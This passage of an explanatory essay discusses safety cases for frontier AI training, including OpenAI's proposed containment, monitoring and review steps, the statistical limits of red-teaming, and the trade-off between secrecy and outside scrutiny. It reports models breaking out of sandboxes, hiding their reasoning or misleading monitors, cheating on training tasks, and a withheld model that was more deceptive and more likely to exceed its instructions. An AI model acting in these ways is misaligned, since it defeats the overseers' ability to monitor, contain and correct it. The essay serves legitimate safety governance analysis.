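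Both sides can fit the incident into their view. People survived it and changed their methods, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But it happened during a test, when developers are supposed to be finding out whether a system is dangerous. The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that within six to twelve months such a group of agents might take over the whole internet, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Even damage on that scale would fall far short of human extinction.

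OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, meaning software barriers around a model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) says the company now disconnects the computers that train its most advanced models from the internet. The company also monitors the models and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

### What a safety case contains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AI developers borrowed the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where a failure can kill many people. The burden of proof falls on the people who want to operate the system rather than on its critics.

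OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. Ideally these would amount to safety cases. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the journalist Bu Shuqing describes three technical parts:

- Alignment training: developers check the training data and repair tasks that would let a model earn a high score by cheating. They also look for signs that it recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
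- Containment: they isolate the model, keep attacking their own defences to find weaknesses, and store records that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring: they watch for known kinds of bad behaviour. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, the company has to start pausing the affected runs.

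The three parts back each other up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each fails in one run in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together in one run in a million. But if one run in 1,000 produces a model that can hide its aims, break out and fool the monitors, all three fail together in at least one run in 1,000. A good safety case therefore has to give reasons to think the safeguards don't share a weakness.

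### What a safety case cannot show

The makers of the landing system in Lighthill's report could support their case partly by calculation. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program meets a safety condition, but Nguyen notes that such methods are hard to apply to today's large models and mostly work where people can state exactly what counts as correct.

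Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, criticised companies' earlier safety policies for setting numerical thresholds without rigorous justification. She also thought red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults, is fundamentally limited as a way to assess safety. If 3,000 independent attempts to escape a sandbox all fail, testers can be 95% sure that fewer than about one such attempt in 1,000 would succeed. At that rate, a training run with a million attempts could still produce up to about 1,000 escapes. The estimate also applies only to attackers like those in the test, whereas the training run is meant to create a more capable model.

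Monitoring may also become less reliable. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that some unreleased models have shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfy human monitors. The claim comes from unnamed sources, so it needs confirmation. If it is true, a safety case can't rely on a model's written reasoning to show its intentions.

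The company that wants to train the model also writes the case, and its own executives judge it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and argued that the problem lies in the companies' culture as well as in specific rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the resignation in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and thinks that determined people can get around any set of rules. Yet he wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's proposal, if fully carried out, would be far better than current practice, though it might not be enough.

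That post is mainly about GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI decided not to release. Tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. The developers found the problem before the public could use the model, but they had to build and run the model to find it.

An imperfect safety case may still be worth having. Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies should adopt rough safety practices early and keep revising them, because mature ones could take decades to develop. He advised critics to look at how often companies revise their rules and whether they answer the questions they left open. This applies the empiricists' method to the rules, and it works as long as people can recover from the mistakes that the early rules allow.

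By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary dated 1 December, reports that the company wants every developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing agreed capability thresholds. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal reportedly leaves open where the threshold should be and how a developer would pass the check.

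### The cost of letting others judge a design

Other people can judge a design properly only if they can see it, but anyone who sees enough detail may be able to build it. When Google's researchers published the transformer, other scientists could check it, and OpenAI could use it to build GPT-4. A vague design is fairly safe to publish, but nobody can tell whether it would work. A published argument that convinces readers a dangerous machine would work also gives them a reason to build it.

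Publishing a model's trained parameters gives away more than publishing its architecture. Someone with only the architecture must still pay to train the model, while someone with the parameters can run it immediately and, as Nguyen points out, nothing inherently stops them from removing its safeguards. He also expects powerful models to become cheaper to develop, so publishing an architecture will probably become riskier over time. Even a safety case can help an attacker if it describes the sandbox and monitors in detail. Future models might learn about them too, since companies train models on published text.

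A designer can show the details to a few trusted judges instead. Amodei has proposed placing an independent evaluator inside each leading company to check its safety practices. Everyone else, like Goldman's novice, would then have to rely on experts whose reasons they can't examine. They would need to know who chose the evaluators and whether the evaluators were free to publish an unfavourable verdict.

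Secrecy also lets mistakes go uncorrected. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result, and partly for that reason relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Szilard's secrecy helped to slow a dangerous project by leaving other scientists with a false belief. An AGI designer who keeps a design secret may be the one left with a false belief, because nobody else will be able to point out the mistake.
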